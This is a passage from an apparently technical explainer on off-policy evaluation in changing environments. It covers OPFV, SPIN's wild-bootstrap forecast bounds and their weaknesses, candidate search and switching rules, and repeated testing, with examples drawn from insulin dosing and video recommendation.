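Now say that Saturdays earned 10 last year but will earn 8 this year, a change that only the reward model can capture. Shimizu and colleagues prove that the bias of OPFV is the average, over matching past dates, of

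(true reward then − true reward at t′) − (predicted reward then − predicted reward at t′)

The model can be wrong about the level of rewards as long as it is right about how they change. If it predicts 13 for last year's Saturdays and 11 for this year's, both predictions are 3 too high, but OPFV still gives the correct answer, 11 + (10 − 13) = 8. If it predicts 13 for both years, it misses the change, and OPFV gives 13 + (10 − 13) = 10, which is 2 too high. The estimate is unbiased if the model gets this change right for all matching dates, states and actions, the target's group occurs in the records, and the behavior policy sometimes took every action the candidate would take.

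This requirement is weaker than predicting rewards correctly, but it still concerns the future. Shimizu and colleagues admit that without data from the target date or strong assumptions, nobody can accurately estimate the part of the reward that the time feature doesn't explain. In their simulations the reward model was a random forest, which averages the rewards of similar past records and so can't continue a trend beyond the last date in its data. If sales have fallen all year, it predicts that next December's sales will be about as low as they were at the end of this year, but no lower.

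A finer time feature lowers the bias but raises the variance, because fewer records match. Grouping by both month and weekday, for example, leaves about one record in 84 for the correction. To choose a feature, Shimizu and colleagues estimate each one's variance and bias, and pick the one with the smallest sum of squared bias and variance. They estimate bias by comparing each feature's result with that of the finest feature on the list, so the estimate is unreliable if the finest feature is itself biased. If rewards follow the school calendar and no feature on the list does, all of them may be wrong in the same way.

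The simulations used one year of records from an environment with eight seasons to estimate a policy's value on dates in the following year. OPFV followed the seasonal changes closely, and did nearly as well with an automatically chosen feature as with the true one. Prognosticator's estimates were sometimes far off, most clearly in the first two seasons of the new year. The test suits OPFV because the user specifies that groups of dates recur, while a regression on time can't learn from a single year that the seasons will repeat. Rewards also jumped between seasons. Shimizu and colleagues describe Prognosticator as a method for abrupt change, but the 2020 paper restricts it to performance that changes smoothly.

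Their test on the Kuaishou video logs is closer to practice. The records ran from July 5 to August 4, 2020, and the policies chose among 100 videos. The table sets the results for OPFV and Prognosticator beside those of methods that ignore time, again as the ratio of watching time to video length over ten runs:

| Method | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, no use of time | 1.02 | 0.70 |
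| Doubly robust, no use of time | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Reward model alone, no use of time | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| OPFV with weekdays | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| OPFV with a chosen time feature | 1.67 | 0.63 |

Matching weekdays raised the doubly robust result from 1.15 to 1.60. This is some evidence that the extra weight helps, although with ten runs the difference is less than two standard errors. The gain of 0.12 over a plain reward model that ignores time is well within chance. The figures are averages of three off-policy estimates on the later month's data, because nobody showed the recommendations to users. One month of logs is too short to show seasonal patterns, so the experiment tests only weekly and similarly short cycles.

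The same regression can also include both trends and recurring dates. The least-squares formula works with any feature whose future value is known, so φ(i) could contain the episode number, a constant, and an indicator that is 1 on weekends and 0 otherwise. The forecast for a Saturday would then continue the overall decline and add the usual weekend difference. This assumes that the weekend difference stays the same. Each additional feature also adds noise to the forecast.

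OPFV is harder to use in a safety test because the user can estimate its variance from the records but not its bias, which depends on future rewards. Shimizu and colleagues state that no estimator is guaranteed to converge to a policy's future value, however many past records are available. A clinic or shop that wanted a lower bound on that value would also have to decide how much next December could differ from the last one.

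## Putting a bound on the forecast with the wild bootstrap

A trend fitted to past estimates gives a single forecast, which is 4.5 for the series 1, 3, 2, 4. If the patient had eaten different meals on those four days, the estimates and the forecast would have been different. We can't measure this variation directly, because that would require repeating the same four days many times.

SPIN instead uses the wild bootstrap to make artificial histories from the real one. For each one, it keeps the fitted trend, gives each day's error a random sign, and fits the trend again. The variation among the refitted forecasts shows how far chance alone could have moved the original forecast.

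### Why more familiar methods do not fit

The standard interval around a regression forecast uses Student's t-distribution and assumes that the noise is normally distributed, with the same variance in every episode. Importance sampling breaks both assumptions. In the two-step example, the candidate's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.42 when the candidate had been running, and 1.99 when the behavior policy chose each action with equal probability. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.42 in the first half of a long record and 1.99 in the second half. The standard formula applies the average variance to every episode, but a forecast from a fitted line gives the newest episodes the most weight, so the standard error is about 23% too small. If the noisier half comes first, the standard error is about 78% too large.

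Bootstraps avoid assuming a particular shape for the noise. Chandak and colleagues considered three common ones and rejected them all:

- The pairs bootstrap draws episodes at random, with replacement, and keeps each estimate together with its episode number. An artificial record may contain day 3 twice and day 1 not at all, although real calendars don't work like that. With only four episodes, 1.6% of the artificial records would consist of one day repeated four times, which is not enough to fit a line.
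- The residual bootstrap keeps the days in place but deals out the errors from a common pool. A huge error from a month with an unsuitable behavior policy can then land in a month with very little noise.
- The block bootstrap copies whole stretches of the series in order to preserve correlation between neighboring days. It assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout.

The pairs bootstrap works in large samples, and its main weakness is inaccuracy in small ones. In *The Wild Bootstrap, Tamed at Last*, Davidson and Flachaire (2007) compared an improved version of it with the wild bootstrap on samples of ten observations with very uneven noise. The improved pairs bootstrap had error rates substantially further from their targets.

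### Flipping the signs

The wild bootstrap goes through these steps:

1. Fit the trend to the estimates and record the error in each episode.
2. Compute the forecast's standard error, ŝ. Square each episode's error, multiply it by the square of that episode's weight in the forecast, add up the results and take the square root.
3. Multiply each error by +1 or −1, with equal probability, and add it back to the fitted trend. This is one artificial history.
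4. Refit the trend to the artificial history, and compute its forecast and standard error, ŝ*, in the same way.
5. Compute the studentized statistic t* = (artificial forecast − original forecast) / ŝ*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and sort the values of t*.

For the series 1, 3, 2, 4, the fitted line passes through 1.3, 2.1, 2.9 and 3.7, so the errors are −0.3, 0.9, −0.9 and 0.3. The episode weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives ŝ = √(0.15² + 0.45² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.56. Flipping the errors' signs gives forecasts of 4.5 ± 0.15 ± 0.45 ± 0.3, with each ± chosen independently. The second error has weight 0, so its sign affects ŝ* but not the forecast.

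There are 16 sign patterns. The table lists eight of them, and the other eight are their mirror images, with t* negated.

| Artificial errors | Forecast | ŝ* | t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, −0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| −0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| 0.3, −0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 5.1 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| −0.3, −0.9, 0.9, −0.3 | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
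| −0.3, 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 | 4.8 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.3, −0.9, 0.9, −0.3 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0 |

One pattern in 16, or about 6%, gives a t* above 1.74. A 90% lower bound is therefore 4.5 − 0.56 × 1.74 ≈ 3.5, and by symmetry a 90% upper bound is about 5.5. A bound that allows only a 2.5% chance of error needs at least six episodes, because with five the most extreme pattern has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Long records have too many patterns to list, so the algorithm uses a random sample of them.

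The wild bootstrap estimates how noisy each day was from that day's single error. It is called "wild" because estimating a whole distribution from one number sounds reckless, and each estimate is very rough. But the forecast depends on a weighted sum of all the errors, so the inaccuracies average out over many episodes. Each error is also reused only on its own day, so noisy months stay noisy in every artificial history.

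The benefit of the wild bootstrap comes from t*, which also captures how unreliable ŝ is. The spread of the artificial forecasts adds no information beyond ŝ, since their standard deviation is always exactly ŝ. Wu and Beran suggested the method in 1986, and Liu developed it in 1988. Mammen proved in 1993 that it works in large samples under a variety of conditions.

### Errors that are too small

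If the noise in the four-episode example were normal and equally large every day, Student's t would be exact and would give a 90% lower bound of 2.3. The wild bootstrap's bound of 3.5 looks far too high by comparison, because a line fitted to only four points passes close to all of them and so fits much of the noise. With equal noise, ŝ² is on average only 37% of the forecast's true variance. Refitting shrinks the artificial errors again, which makes the values of t* larger but only partly corrects the problem.

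The effect shrinks as the record gets longer, but slowly for flexible trends. With 100 episodes, a straight line absorbs about 4% of the variance of the newest day's noise, while a polynomial with seven coefficients absorbs about 39%. The newest day also has the largest weight in the forecast.

A standard remedy is to enlarge each error by dividing it by one minus its leverage, the share of that day's noise variance that the fit absorbs. In the example, this raises ŝ from 0.56 to 1.29. In Davidson and Flachaire's experiments, this correction gave the most accurate tests when the regression had several terms. SPIN's formulas use the raw errors instead. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Linear Regressions with Many Covariates*, a 2025 paper, presents a modified wild bootstrap that remains valid in large samples even when the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of observations.

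It also matters which fit the errors come from. To test whether the true performance in episode 5 is 3, for example, one can fit the best line that passes through 3 in that episode and flip the signs of the errors from this restricted fit. A confidence interval then consists of all the values that such tests do not reject. This takes more computation than SPIN's method, which uses the errors from the unrestricted fit.

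*Asymptotic Theory and Wild Bootstrap Inference with Clustered Errors* (Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen, 2019) compared the two approaches in simulations with correlated groups of observations. Tests based on unrestricted errors rejected true hypotheses too often, which corresponds to intervals that are too narrow. Tests based on restricted errors and random signs had very accurate error rates, except when one group was much larger than the rest. Davidson and Flachaire found a smaller difference in most of their designs, but also recommend building intervals from restricted tests when reliability is essential.

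Restricted errors can make the test exact in one special case, when the hypothesis fixes every coefficient of the trend and the noise is symmetric around zero. The errors are then the noise itself, and every sign pattern was equally likely, so the artificial histories are as likely as the real one. Davidson and Flachaire prove that in this case the test has the right error rate at any sample size, apart from rounding to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. This covers a constant trend, which has one coefficient, but not a forecast from a line, because many lines pass through the same value in episode k + δ.

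### The coverage theorem

Theorem 2 of the SPIN paper states that, as the number of episodes k grows,

Pr( ρ̂ − ŝ·t*₁₋α⸝₂ ≤ ρ(π, k + δ) ≤ ρ̂ − ŝ·t*α⸝₂ ) → 1 − α

where ρ̂ is the forecast and the subscripts of t* denote percentiles. The upper percentile gives the lower bound, because a large positive t* represents a history in which the forecast came out too high.

The theorem assumes the smooth-performance equation, full support and independent episodes. For simplicity, its proof uses a Fourier basis. The proof also uses a result by Djogbenou and colleagues, who showed that the distribution of t* approaches that of the real statistic for any weighted sum of regression coefficients. A forecast is such a sum, with the basis functions at episode k + δ as the weights. SPIN's proof assumes bounded noise, but the original result needs only slightly more than a finite variance.

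The theorem applies only in the limit as the number of episodes grows, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number. The wild bootstrap has the same weakness as other asymptotic bounds for the policy that fails on 1% of days. If the record contains no bad day, every error is zero and flipping the signs changes nothing, so the interval shrinks to a single point that does not account for the risk of a bad day. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is not guaranteed for finite samples and rely on simulations to show that the failure rate stays near its target.

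### The wrong trend

The interval measures noise around the chosen trend and is calculated as if that trend were correct. It can be far off if the insulin candidate's performance follows the 14-month cycle from the earlier table. Even with exact values for the first six months, a fitted line forecasts 31.5 for month 10 with a standard error of 1.3, while the true value is 71.

More data from the same six months would not help, since the errors come from the curve of the cycle rather than from noise. Noise would at least widen the interval. A narrow interval therefore doesn't show that the forecast is reliable, especially for a date well beyond the record.

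### Days that depend on each other

Assigning signs at random treats the errors as independent, so it breaks up runs of bad days, such as those during a week-long cold. Suppose the correlation between one day's noise and the next day's is 0.5, and it halves with each further day. In a long record, a forecast from a fitted line then has three times the variance given by ŝ², so a lower bound that should be too high 2.5% of the time is too high about 13% of the time.

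Friedrich, Smeekes and Urbain (2018), in *Autoregressive Wild Bootstrap Inference for Nonparametric Trends*, studied a version for correlated noise. It multiplies the errors by random numbers that are themselves correlated:

ξₜ = γξₜ₋₁ + νₜ

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly neighboring multipliers resemble each other, and νₜ is fresh normal noise with variance 1 − γ². (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) Runs of bad days then tend to stay together. In simulations with 200 observations, they measured how often 95% intervals contained the true trend:

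| Correlation between neighboring errors | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wild bootstrap | 99.7% | 95.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Autoregressive, γ = 0.2 | 99.6% | 95.7% | 91.7% | 81.4% |
| Autoregressive, γ = 0.4 | 99.2% | 94.6% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
| Autoregressive, γ = 0.6 | 97.7% | 91.7% | 88.7% | 81.5% |

The improvement at a correlation of 0.5 is modest. Friedrich and colleagues explain that their trend estimate, a local average, follows clusters of high or low values away from the true trend, and wider multipliers cannot correct this. When about 70% of the observations were missing, coverage under strong correlation rose to nearly 90%, because the remaining observations were less correlated. They applied the method to ethane measurements from the Swiss Alps, where clouds often prevent readings. The method can handle these gaps because each remaining error keeps its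 date, so it would also suit a patient who skips days.

Chandak and colleagues suggest such methods as a way to extend SPIN. But the proof by Friedrich and colleagues excludes the edges of the record, where the local average is unreliable, so it doesn't cover a forecast, which lies beyond the edge. *Two-Point Dependent Wild Bootstrap for Weakly Dependent Estimating Equations* (2026) describes a newer version that keeps the multipliers at +1 and −1 but correlates their signs. In its regression experiments, tests meant to reject true hypotheses 5% of the time did so 5.9% of the time with 100 observations, 6.1% with 200 and 5.1% with 400.

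SPIN creates another kind of dependence by design, because it uses this month's records to choose next month's policy. The behavior policy in later episodes therefore depends on chance outcomes in earlier ones. The later estimates are still unbiased under passive change, but the size of their noise depends on those earlier outcomes.

This matters in an extreme case where performance is constant and an analyst averages the estimates from two equally long periods. If the first estimate is too high by at least 1.96 standard errors, the system switches to the candidate, whose later results have almost no noise. Otherwise it keeps a behavior policy so unlike the candidate that the second estimate is far noisier than the first. The 97.5% lower bound fails every time the system switches, which is 2.5% of the time, and in 2.5% of the remaining cases, for a total of about 4.9%. The theorem rules this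 out by assuming independent episodes, but the algorithm's own switching can cause it, probably in a milder form.

### Skewed noise

Random signs make the errors in every artificial history symmetric, so an error of +300 is as likely as one of −300. Estimates from importance sampling rarely have symmetric errors. In the ten-step example, the last weight has a skewness of about 27, whereas an exponential distribution, already very lopsided, has a skewness of 2.

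Djogbenou and colleagues calculated that the bootstrap's error from skewness shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. This error cancels in a symmetric two-sided test, where one tail fails too often and the other too rarely, but not in a safety test for a policy, which compares a lower bound with an upper bound. For a one-step forecast from a line fitted to 100 episodes, their formula implies that a skewness of −2 raises the lower bound's failure rate from 2.5% to about 4.6%, and a skewness of +2 lowers it to about 0.4%. The approximation no longer holds at a skewness of 27.

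The direction of the error depends on the sign of the rewards. If rewards are positive, a few very large importance weights produce very large positive estimates, and the candidate's lower bound tends to be too low. In the insulin problem the rewards are penalties, so the same weights produce very large negative estimates. A record that happens to contain none of these estimates makes the candidate's performance look better and less uncertain than it is, so the lower bound is too high too often.

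Mammen proposed different multipliers to deal with skewness. Each error is multiplied by about −0.62 with probability 0.72 or by about 1.62 with probability 0.28, so an error of 0.9 becomes −0.56 or 1.46.

| Average value of the multiplier's | first power | square | cube | fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mammen's multipliers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A multiplier with mean 0 and variance 1 preserves the skewness of the errors if its cube averages 1, and the weight of their tails if its fourth power averages 1. No multiplier can do both, because if the cube averages 1, the fourth power must average at least 2. The only multipliers that preserve the tails are random signs, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability.

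In practice, random signs are usually more accurate than Mammen's multipliers. Davidson and Flachaire compared the two with normal and with highly skewed noise. With ten observations, random signs were generally more accurate and never worse. With 100 skewed observations of uneven variance, they were still more accurate, although their error had shrunk less than that of Mammen's multipliers. Djogbenou and colleagues also found random signs better in most of their simulations, which used moderately skewed noise. None of these experiments had noise as skewed as long episodes can produce.

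*Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026) offers an alternative that uses a formula to correct for skewness. In a test of whether exponential noise has a mean of zero, this method's error rate approached 5% more quickly than the wild bootstrap's. In theory, the pairs bootstrap also corrects for skewness in this test, which random signs do not, although it has drawbacks with time series.

### Expected performance and what actually happens

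SPIN's interval covers ρ(π, k + δ), the policy's expected performance in episode k + δ. The supplement calls it a "prediction interval", which in statistics usually means a range for a future observation. Here that observation would be the return on the day itself, which also depends on meals, colds and the policy's random choices.

An interval for tomorrow's expected performance is much narrower than a range for tomorrow's actual return. Suppose an analyst has 100 days of directly observed returns with a standard deviation of 10, and a straight line is the right trend. A 95% interval for expected performance extends about 4 points in each direction, while a range that contains the actual return 95% of the time extends about 20. With 10,000 days, the interval for expected performance would shrink to 0.4 points in each direction, but the range for the return would hardly change.

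The safety guarantee is about expected performance, so a correct decision may look wrong for a while. In month 7 of the insulin example, the candidate's expected score is 54 and the baseline's is 62. If daily returns are normal and independent, the candidate would still score higher on about 29% of days. Averaging reduces this noise, and the standard deviation of a policy's realized 30-day average is only 1.8 points. SPIN bounds the mean expected performance over the δ episodes for which a policy will run, which is closer to what a clinic would observe than a single day's forecast.

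Adding the regression errors to the forecast doesn't give a range for realized returns, because those errors measure the spread of the importance sampling estimates, which is a poor guide to how much the patient's returns would vary from day to day. In the example with two insulin settings, the estimates were 162 or 18 on days when the return would have been about 90.

Flipping signs also fails to measure uncertainty about the spread of the noise. *Control VAR* (2025), a paper on inference in macroeconomics, examines this problem in models that predict several economic series from their past values. The random-sign bootstrap works for the models' slopes but fails for quantities computed from the variance of the noise. The variance is estimated from squared residuals, and squaring removes the sign, so the estimate barely changes from one artificial history to the next. With a long enough record,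 the resulting intervals almost never contain the true value. A hospital that cares about a policy's worst days as well as its average would need another method.

### Bounds that hold for a finite record

Under SPIN's trend assumption, an interval with guaranteed coverage for a finite record is possible. The forecast's error is the sum of each episode's noise times its weight wᵢ, and the weights depend only on the episode numbers and the basis. If each estimate lies in a range of width r and its noise averages zero given everything that happened before, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies. With probability at least 1 − α, the forecast exceeds the true performance by no more than

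r·√( Σ wᵢ² · ln(1/α) / 2 )

The bound assumes that the forecasting model captures the trend correctly and that the noise averages zero given the past. It doesn't require symmetric noise, equal variances or a large sample. Because the noise condition is conditional on the past, behavior policies can be chosen using earlier results.

The guaranteed bound is much wider than the wild bootstrap's. For returns between 0 and 1, 100 episodes and α = 2.5%, its margin is 0.14 for an average and 0.27 for a one-step forecast from a fitted line. If the baseline policy's forecast had the same margin, the candidate's forecast would have to exceed it by 0.55. The wild bootstrap's margin would be about 0.08 for each policy if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. Importance sampling makes the guaranteed bound wider still. In the ten-step example, with up to one point per step, returns cannot exceed 10,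 but the importance sampling estimates can range from 0 to about 801, which makes the guaranteed bound useless.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh avoided this problem for averages by capping the largest estimates. This doesn't work for a forecast from a fitted line, because lowering an estimate that has a negative weight raises the forecast, so the result might no longer be a valid lower bound.

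With probability 95%, every interval in a confidence sequence contains its true value, however many times someone checks the data. The simplest construction divides the permitted error probability α among the checks, giving check j a share of α/(j(j + 1)). These shares add up to no more than α, even over infinitely many checks. By the twelfth monthly check, the Azuma–Hoeffding margin is 64% wider than for a single check, but the chance of any error over the year stays below 5%, compared with the 60% limit for separate tests.

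More efficient methods treat the test as a bet against a proposed value. If the value is right, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The test can therefore reject the value as soon as the gambler reaches 20. This works most directly for a fixed quantity, such as a constant average. A forecast target moves with every new episode, so the bets have to be on the coefficients of the trend. A monthly search that proposes new candidates also needs protection against error for each candidate.

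Some recent methods also use random signs but don't need a large sample. *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (2025) bounds the error of a fitted prediction model of any complexity, using one set of random signs and one refit. Its guarantee holds for a finite sample but covers only the average error at the points already observed. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) extends the idea to inputs drawn at random. Episode k + δ is neither an observed point nor a random draw from the past, so a bound on a forecast still requires assuming that the trend will continue.

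## Searching for a candidate and deciding whether to switch

The wild bootstrap gives SPIN a lower bound on a candidate policy's future performance and an upper bound on the baseline policy's. SPIN still needs a candidate to test, and it has to repeat the test as new episodes come in. Chandak and colleagues run it as a loop:

1. Run the current policy for δ episodes, and record the states, actions, rewards and the probability of each action.
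2. Split the new episodes into two parts. Add one part to the training set and the other to the test set.
3. Search the training set for the policy with the highest lower bound on its average performance over the next δ episodes. This policy is the candidate.
4. On the test set, compute the candidate's lower bound and the baseline policy's upper bound for those same δ episodes.
5. Run the candidate next if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. Otherwise run the baseline. Return to step 1.

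In the experiments, δ was 2, 4, 6 or 8, so the simulated diabetes patient's treatment was reviewed every two to eight days.

### Separate episodes for the search and the test

Like the 2015 method for stationary environments, SPIN tests its candidate on held-out episodes, because a search tends to find policies that look good only by chance. Suppose 100 candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline, and their forecasts have independent errors with a standard error of 4 points. The best-looking candidate will appear about 10 points better than it is. If each lower bound has a 2.5% chance of being too high, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 100 bounds is too high. Real candidates are evaluated on the same episodes, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. But a search over continuous settings also covers far more than 100 policies.

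Episodes in the training and test sets keep their original numbers, so SPIN can fit a trend to each set despite the gaps. SPIN also splits every new batch, so both sets contain episodes from every batch. For a straight line fitted to 100 episodes, testing on every other episode makes the forecast's standard error about 1.4 times what it would be with all 100. Testing on the first 50 would make it 3.7 times what it would be with all 100, because the forecast would have to extend much further ahead.

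Using separate data to choose a candidate and to test it makes it harder for good candidates to pass, and other methods try to let more of them through. *BRIDGE* (2026), a test for accepting model updates, also separates the data this way. On four collections of updates, it accepted 1.1 to 1.9 times as many updates as two ordinary holdout splits did.

SPIN also tests only one candidate per round. *CSPI-MT* (2024) argues that a single candidate often fails when the data are noisy and the improvement is small, so it tests several with lower bounds that hold simultaneously. But dividing a 2.5% error rate equally among five candidates makes each margin about 31% wider.

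### Finding the highest lower bound

The 2015 method looks for the policy with the highest predicted performance among those likely to pass the test, while SPIN looks for the policy with the highest lower bound. Suppose one policy has a forecast of 70 with a standard error of 8, and another has a forecast of 66 with a standard error of 2. Their lower bounds are about 54 and 62. If the baseline's upper bound is 60, only the second policy can pass, although the first may well be better.

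This rule favors policies similar to those already in use, because their importance weights vary less. If the search selects the baseline, the baseline stays in use, since a policy's lower bound cannot exceed its own upper bound.

SPIN searches by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the policy's parameters θ a little in the direction that raises the lower bound fastest. In the experiments it took between 4 and 40 steps per round. Each step needs the derivative of the lower bound with respect to θ, so the calculation has to run backward through the whole bootstrap. Once the random signs are fixed, the bootstrap is ordinary arithmetic except for the step that sorts the results of the artificial histories.

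Suppose four artificial histories give forecasts of 61, 58, 64 and 60, and the lower bound is the smallest of them. A tiny change in θ might turn these into 61.1, 58.2, 63.9 and 60.1. The order is the same, so the bound still comes from the second history, and the bound's derivative is the derivative of that history's forecast. The sorted list equals Γ times the unsorted one, where Γ is a matrix of zeros and ones that encodes the order. Small changes in θ leave Γ the same, so the algorithm can treat it as a constant and multiply by its transpose, which undoes the sorting. This fails only if two forecasts are equal, and Chandak and colleagues assume that there is always some minimum gap between them.

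The search and the test use different kinds of interval. The search uses the percentile method, which sorts the artificial forecasts and reads the bound from the list. With 200 artificial histories, as in the experiments, the 2.5% bound is the fifth-lowest forecast. The test uses the studentized statistic t*, with 500 histories. Computing t* requires a separate standard error for every history, which would take a lot of computation to repeat at each step of the search.

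The percentile method is usually less accurate because it ignores the uncertainty in the standard error. For the series 1, 3, 2, 4, the lowest artificial forecast is 3.6, so the percentile bound cannot go below 3.6 at any confidence level. The studentized bound can be as low as 3.4. Inaccurate bounds matter less in the search because the candidate must still pass the test. They can waste a round on a poor candidate, but they don't make the test less reliable.

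The search probably doesn't need the bootstrap. The artificial forecasts have a standard deviation of exactly ŝ, the forecast's estimated standard error, and are roughly normal if no single error dominates. The percentile bound is then about ρ̂ − 1.96ŝ, which the search could maximize directly.

The search also adds an entropy bonus, which is λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is. For a choice between two actions, the entropy is 0.69 if both are equally likely, 0.33 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.06 if they are 99% and 1%. With λ = 1, the search would choose the 90% policy over the 99% policy unless the 90% policy's lower bound were more than 0.27 worse.

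An accepted candidate becomes the next behavior policy, so the bonus trades some performance now for better data later. A diabetes patient, for example, would sometimes receive a dose that looks second best. The safety test does not use the bonus, and the bonus does not guarantee that every action keeps the minimum probability that the coverage theorem requires.

### How far ahead the candidate must be

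In the text of the SPIN paper, when α = 5%, each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) also computes lower and upper bounds on performance without running the new policy, but in a setting that does not change.

SPIN's pseudocode is stricter than its text. It passes α/2 to a routine that computes a two-sided interval, and the routine halves this again to cover both sides. But SPIN uses only one side of each interval, so with α = 5%, each bound has a 1.25% chance of error and the total is 2.5% instead of 5%. This is safe but makes the margins about 14% wider. If the simulations followed the pseudocode, a measured failure rate near 5% would be about twice the rate the bounds were designed to allow.

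Comparing two separate bounds is more cautious than necessary, even with the error budget in the text. The candidate has to be far enough ahead to allow for large errors in both its own forecast and the baseline's, in opposite directions, which is much less likely than either error alone. A single lower bound on the difference between the two policies avoids this problem. The table assumes that each forecast's error is normally distributed with a standard error of 3 points.

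| Rule | Errors of the two forecasts | Lead needed | Chance of switching if the policies are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bounds, 1.25% each | Independent | 13.4 | 0.08% |
| Two bounds, 2.5% each | Independent | 11.8 | 0.3% |
| One bound on the difference, 5% | Independent | 7.0 | 5% |
| One bound on the difference, 5% | Correlation of 0.8 | 3.1 | 5% |

A candidate 9 points ahead would pass the third test but fail the first two. In the last row, the same lucky and unlucky days affect both forecasts, so the shared errors cancel out in the difference.

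SPIN could use such a bound with little extra work. It would subtract the baseline's estimate from the candidate's for each test episode. It would then fit one trend to these differences and bootstrap it once. The forecast difference would be the same as before, since least squares is linear. The assumed trend would have to hold only for the difference. The gain would be smaller where importance sampling causes most of the noise.

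Sawarni and colleagues use a bound on the difference in their method for unchanging environments. Their learner may abstain from making a recommendation for some patients, who then get the baseline treatment. The candidate and baseline policies are identical for these patients, so these patients add nothing to the estimated difference. They generate several candidates that abstain to different degrees and test them in turn, starting with the one trained with the least encouragement to abstain. They divide the error rate among the tests. With five candidates and a total error rate of 5%, each test gets 1%, and the multiple of the standard error used in the bound rises from 1.645 to 2.33.

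In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. It found improvements more often than the 2015 method did when it had 1,000 or more records, but with 500 or fewer, simply testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better.

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a question and a scoring program picks the best. A larger N can make the chosen answers worse, because a bad answer has more chances to get a high score by mistake. The paper's rule computes a lower bound on the improvement over N = 1 for every N on a short list, then picks the N with the highest bound, or stays with N = 1 if no bound is positive.

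This rule needs no separate test set for choosing N, because its bounds hold for every N in the list at once. To compute them, Schweisthal and colleagues multiply each record's deviation from the average by a random number, much as the wild bootstrap does, and find the largest resulting error across the list. This method accounts for the similar errors of neighboring values of N, unlike simply dividing the error rate among them. In tests on school mathematics problems, the rule made fewer harmful choices than one that picked the N with the highest estimated value. The guarantee holds only for large samples of independent records from an unchanging source, and it would be hard to extend to SPIN's search, where the candidates do not form a short list.

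### A baseline that drifts too

The 2015 method and *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) both compare the candidate with a fixed minimum performance. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) raises the minimum from one round to the next. If the environment deteriorates, every policy may fall below the minimum, and the test will reject even a candidate much better than the baseline. This is more likely when the minimum only rises.

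SPIN avoids this by forecasting the baseline's performance as well, but its guarantee is only relative to the baseline, so a policy that passes may still be dangerous. A clinic that considers any score below 50 unacceptable could add an alarm that goes off whenever the lower bound for the policy about to run is below 50. It could also set separate requirements for specific harms, such as low blood sugar. For stationary data, *SNPL* (2025) describes a rule that returns to the baseline if the lower bound for any such requirement is below zero.

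The guarantee also depends on which policy is the baseline after a switch. Chandak and colleagues write that an accepted candidate replaces the baseline, but their pseudocode appears to compare every candidate with the original policy. Suppose the doctor's settings always score 62, and SPIN replaces them with a candidate that scores 70 at first but later declines to 50. If this candidate is now the baseline, the next one only has to beat 50, and a failed test leaves the patient with a policy 12 points worse than the doctor's settings. If the doctor's settings remain the baseline, SPIN returns to them after δ episodes unless another candidate passes. Keeping the original baseline is safer, but SPIN may drop a good policy because one later test was inconclusive.

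### Repeated tests on reused data

As with the 2015 method, SPIN's guarantee applies to each decision separately. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of approving a bad policy, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reviewing a diabetes treatment every two to eight days means 45 to 182 tests a year, for which the guarantee would allow about two to nine bad decisions on average. The actual number should be lower, because the two-bound test is very conservative and many candidates will be real improvements.

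The 64% figure applies when every test uses new data, but SPIN collects too little data per round for that. If δ is 4 and half the episodes go to the test set, each round adds only two test episodes, and a straight line fits any two points exactly. SPIN therefore keeps and reuses all earlier test episodes.

Reusing test data makes the errors of successive tests similar. If the test set happens to contain days that favored larger doses, those doses will look better again in the next round. Suppose an analyst repeatedly tests one policy whose performance is constant. The analyst collects 20 equal batches of data and, after each batch, applies an ordinary two-sided 5% test to the average of all the data so far. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. This is less than the 64% for 20 independent tests, but it grows toward 100% as testing continues.

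Earlier tests can also influence the search, even though it never uses the test episodes, because their results determine which policy runs next and therefore what new training data is collected. The tests affect the search only through the decision to switch or stay, so the effect is probably much weaker than if the search used the test set directly. Chandak and colleagues argue from their simulations that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a stationary environment. This comparison is lenient because the error from assuming stationarity was large.

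One remedy is to use confidence sequences, because ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, as *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) notes. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) proposes a "gated deployment", in which a new policy waits in a staging area while the old one continues to collect data. As the data accumulate, the confidence sequence for the new policy's performance narrows.

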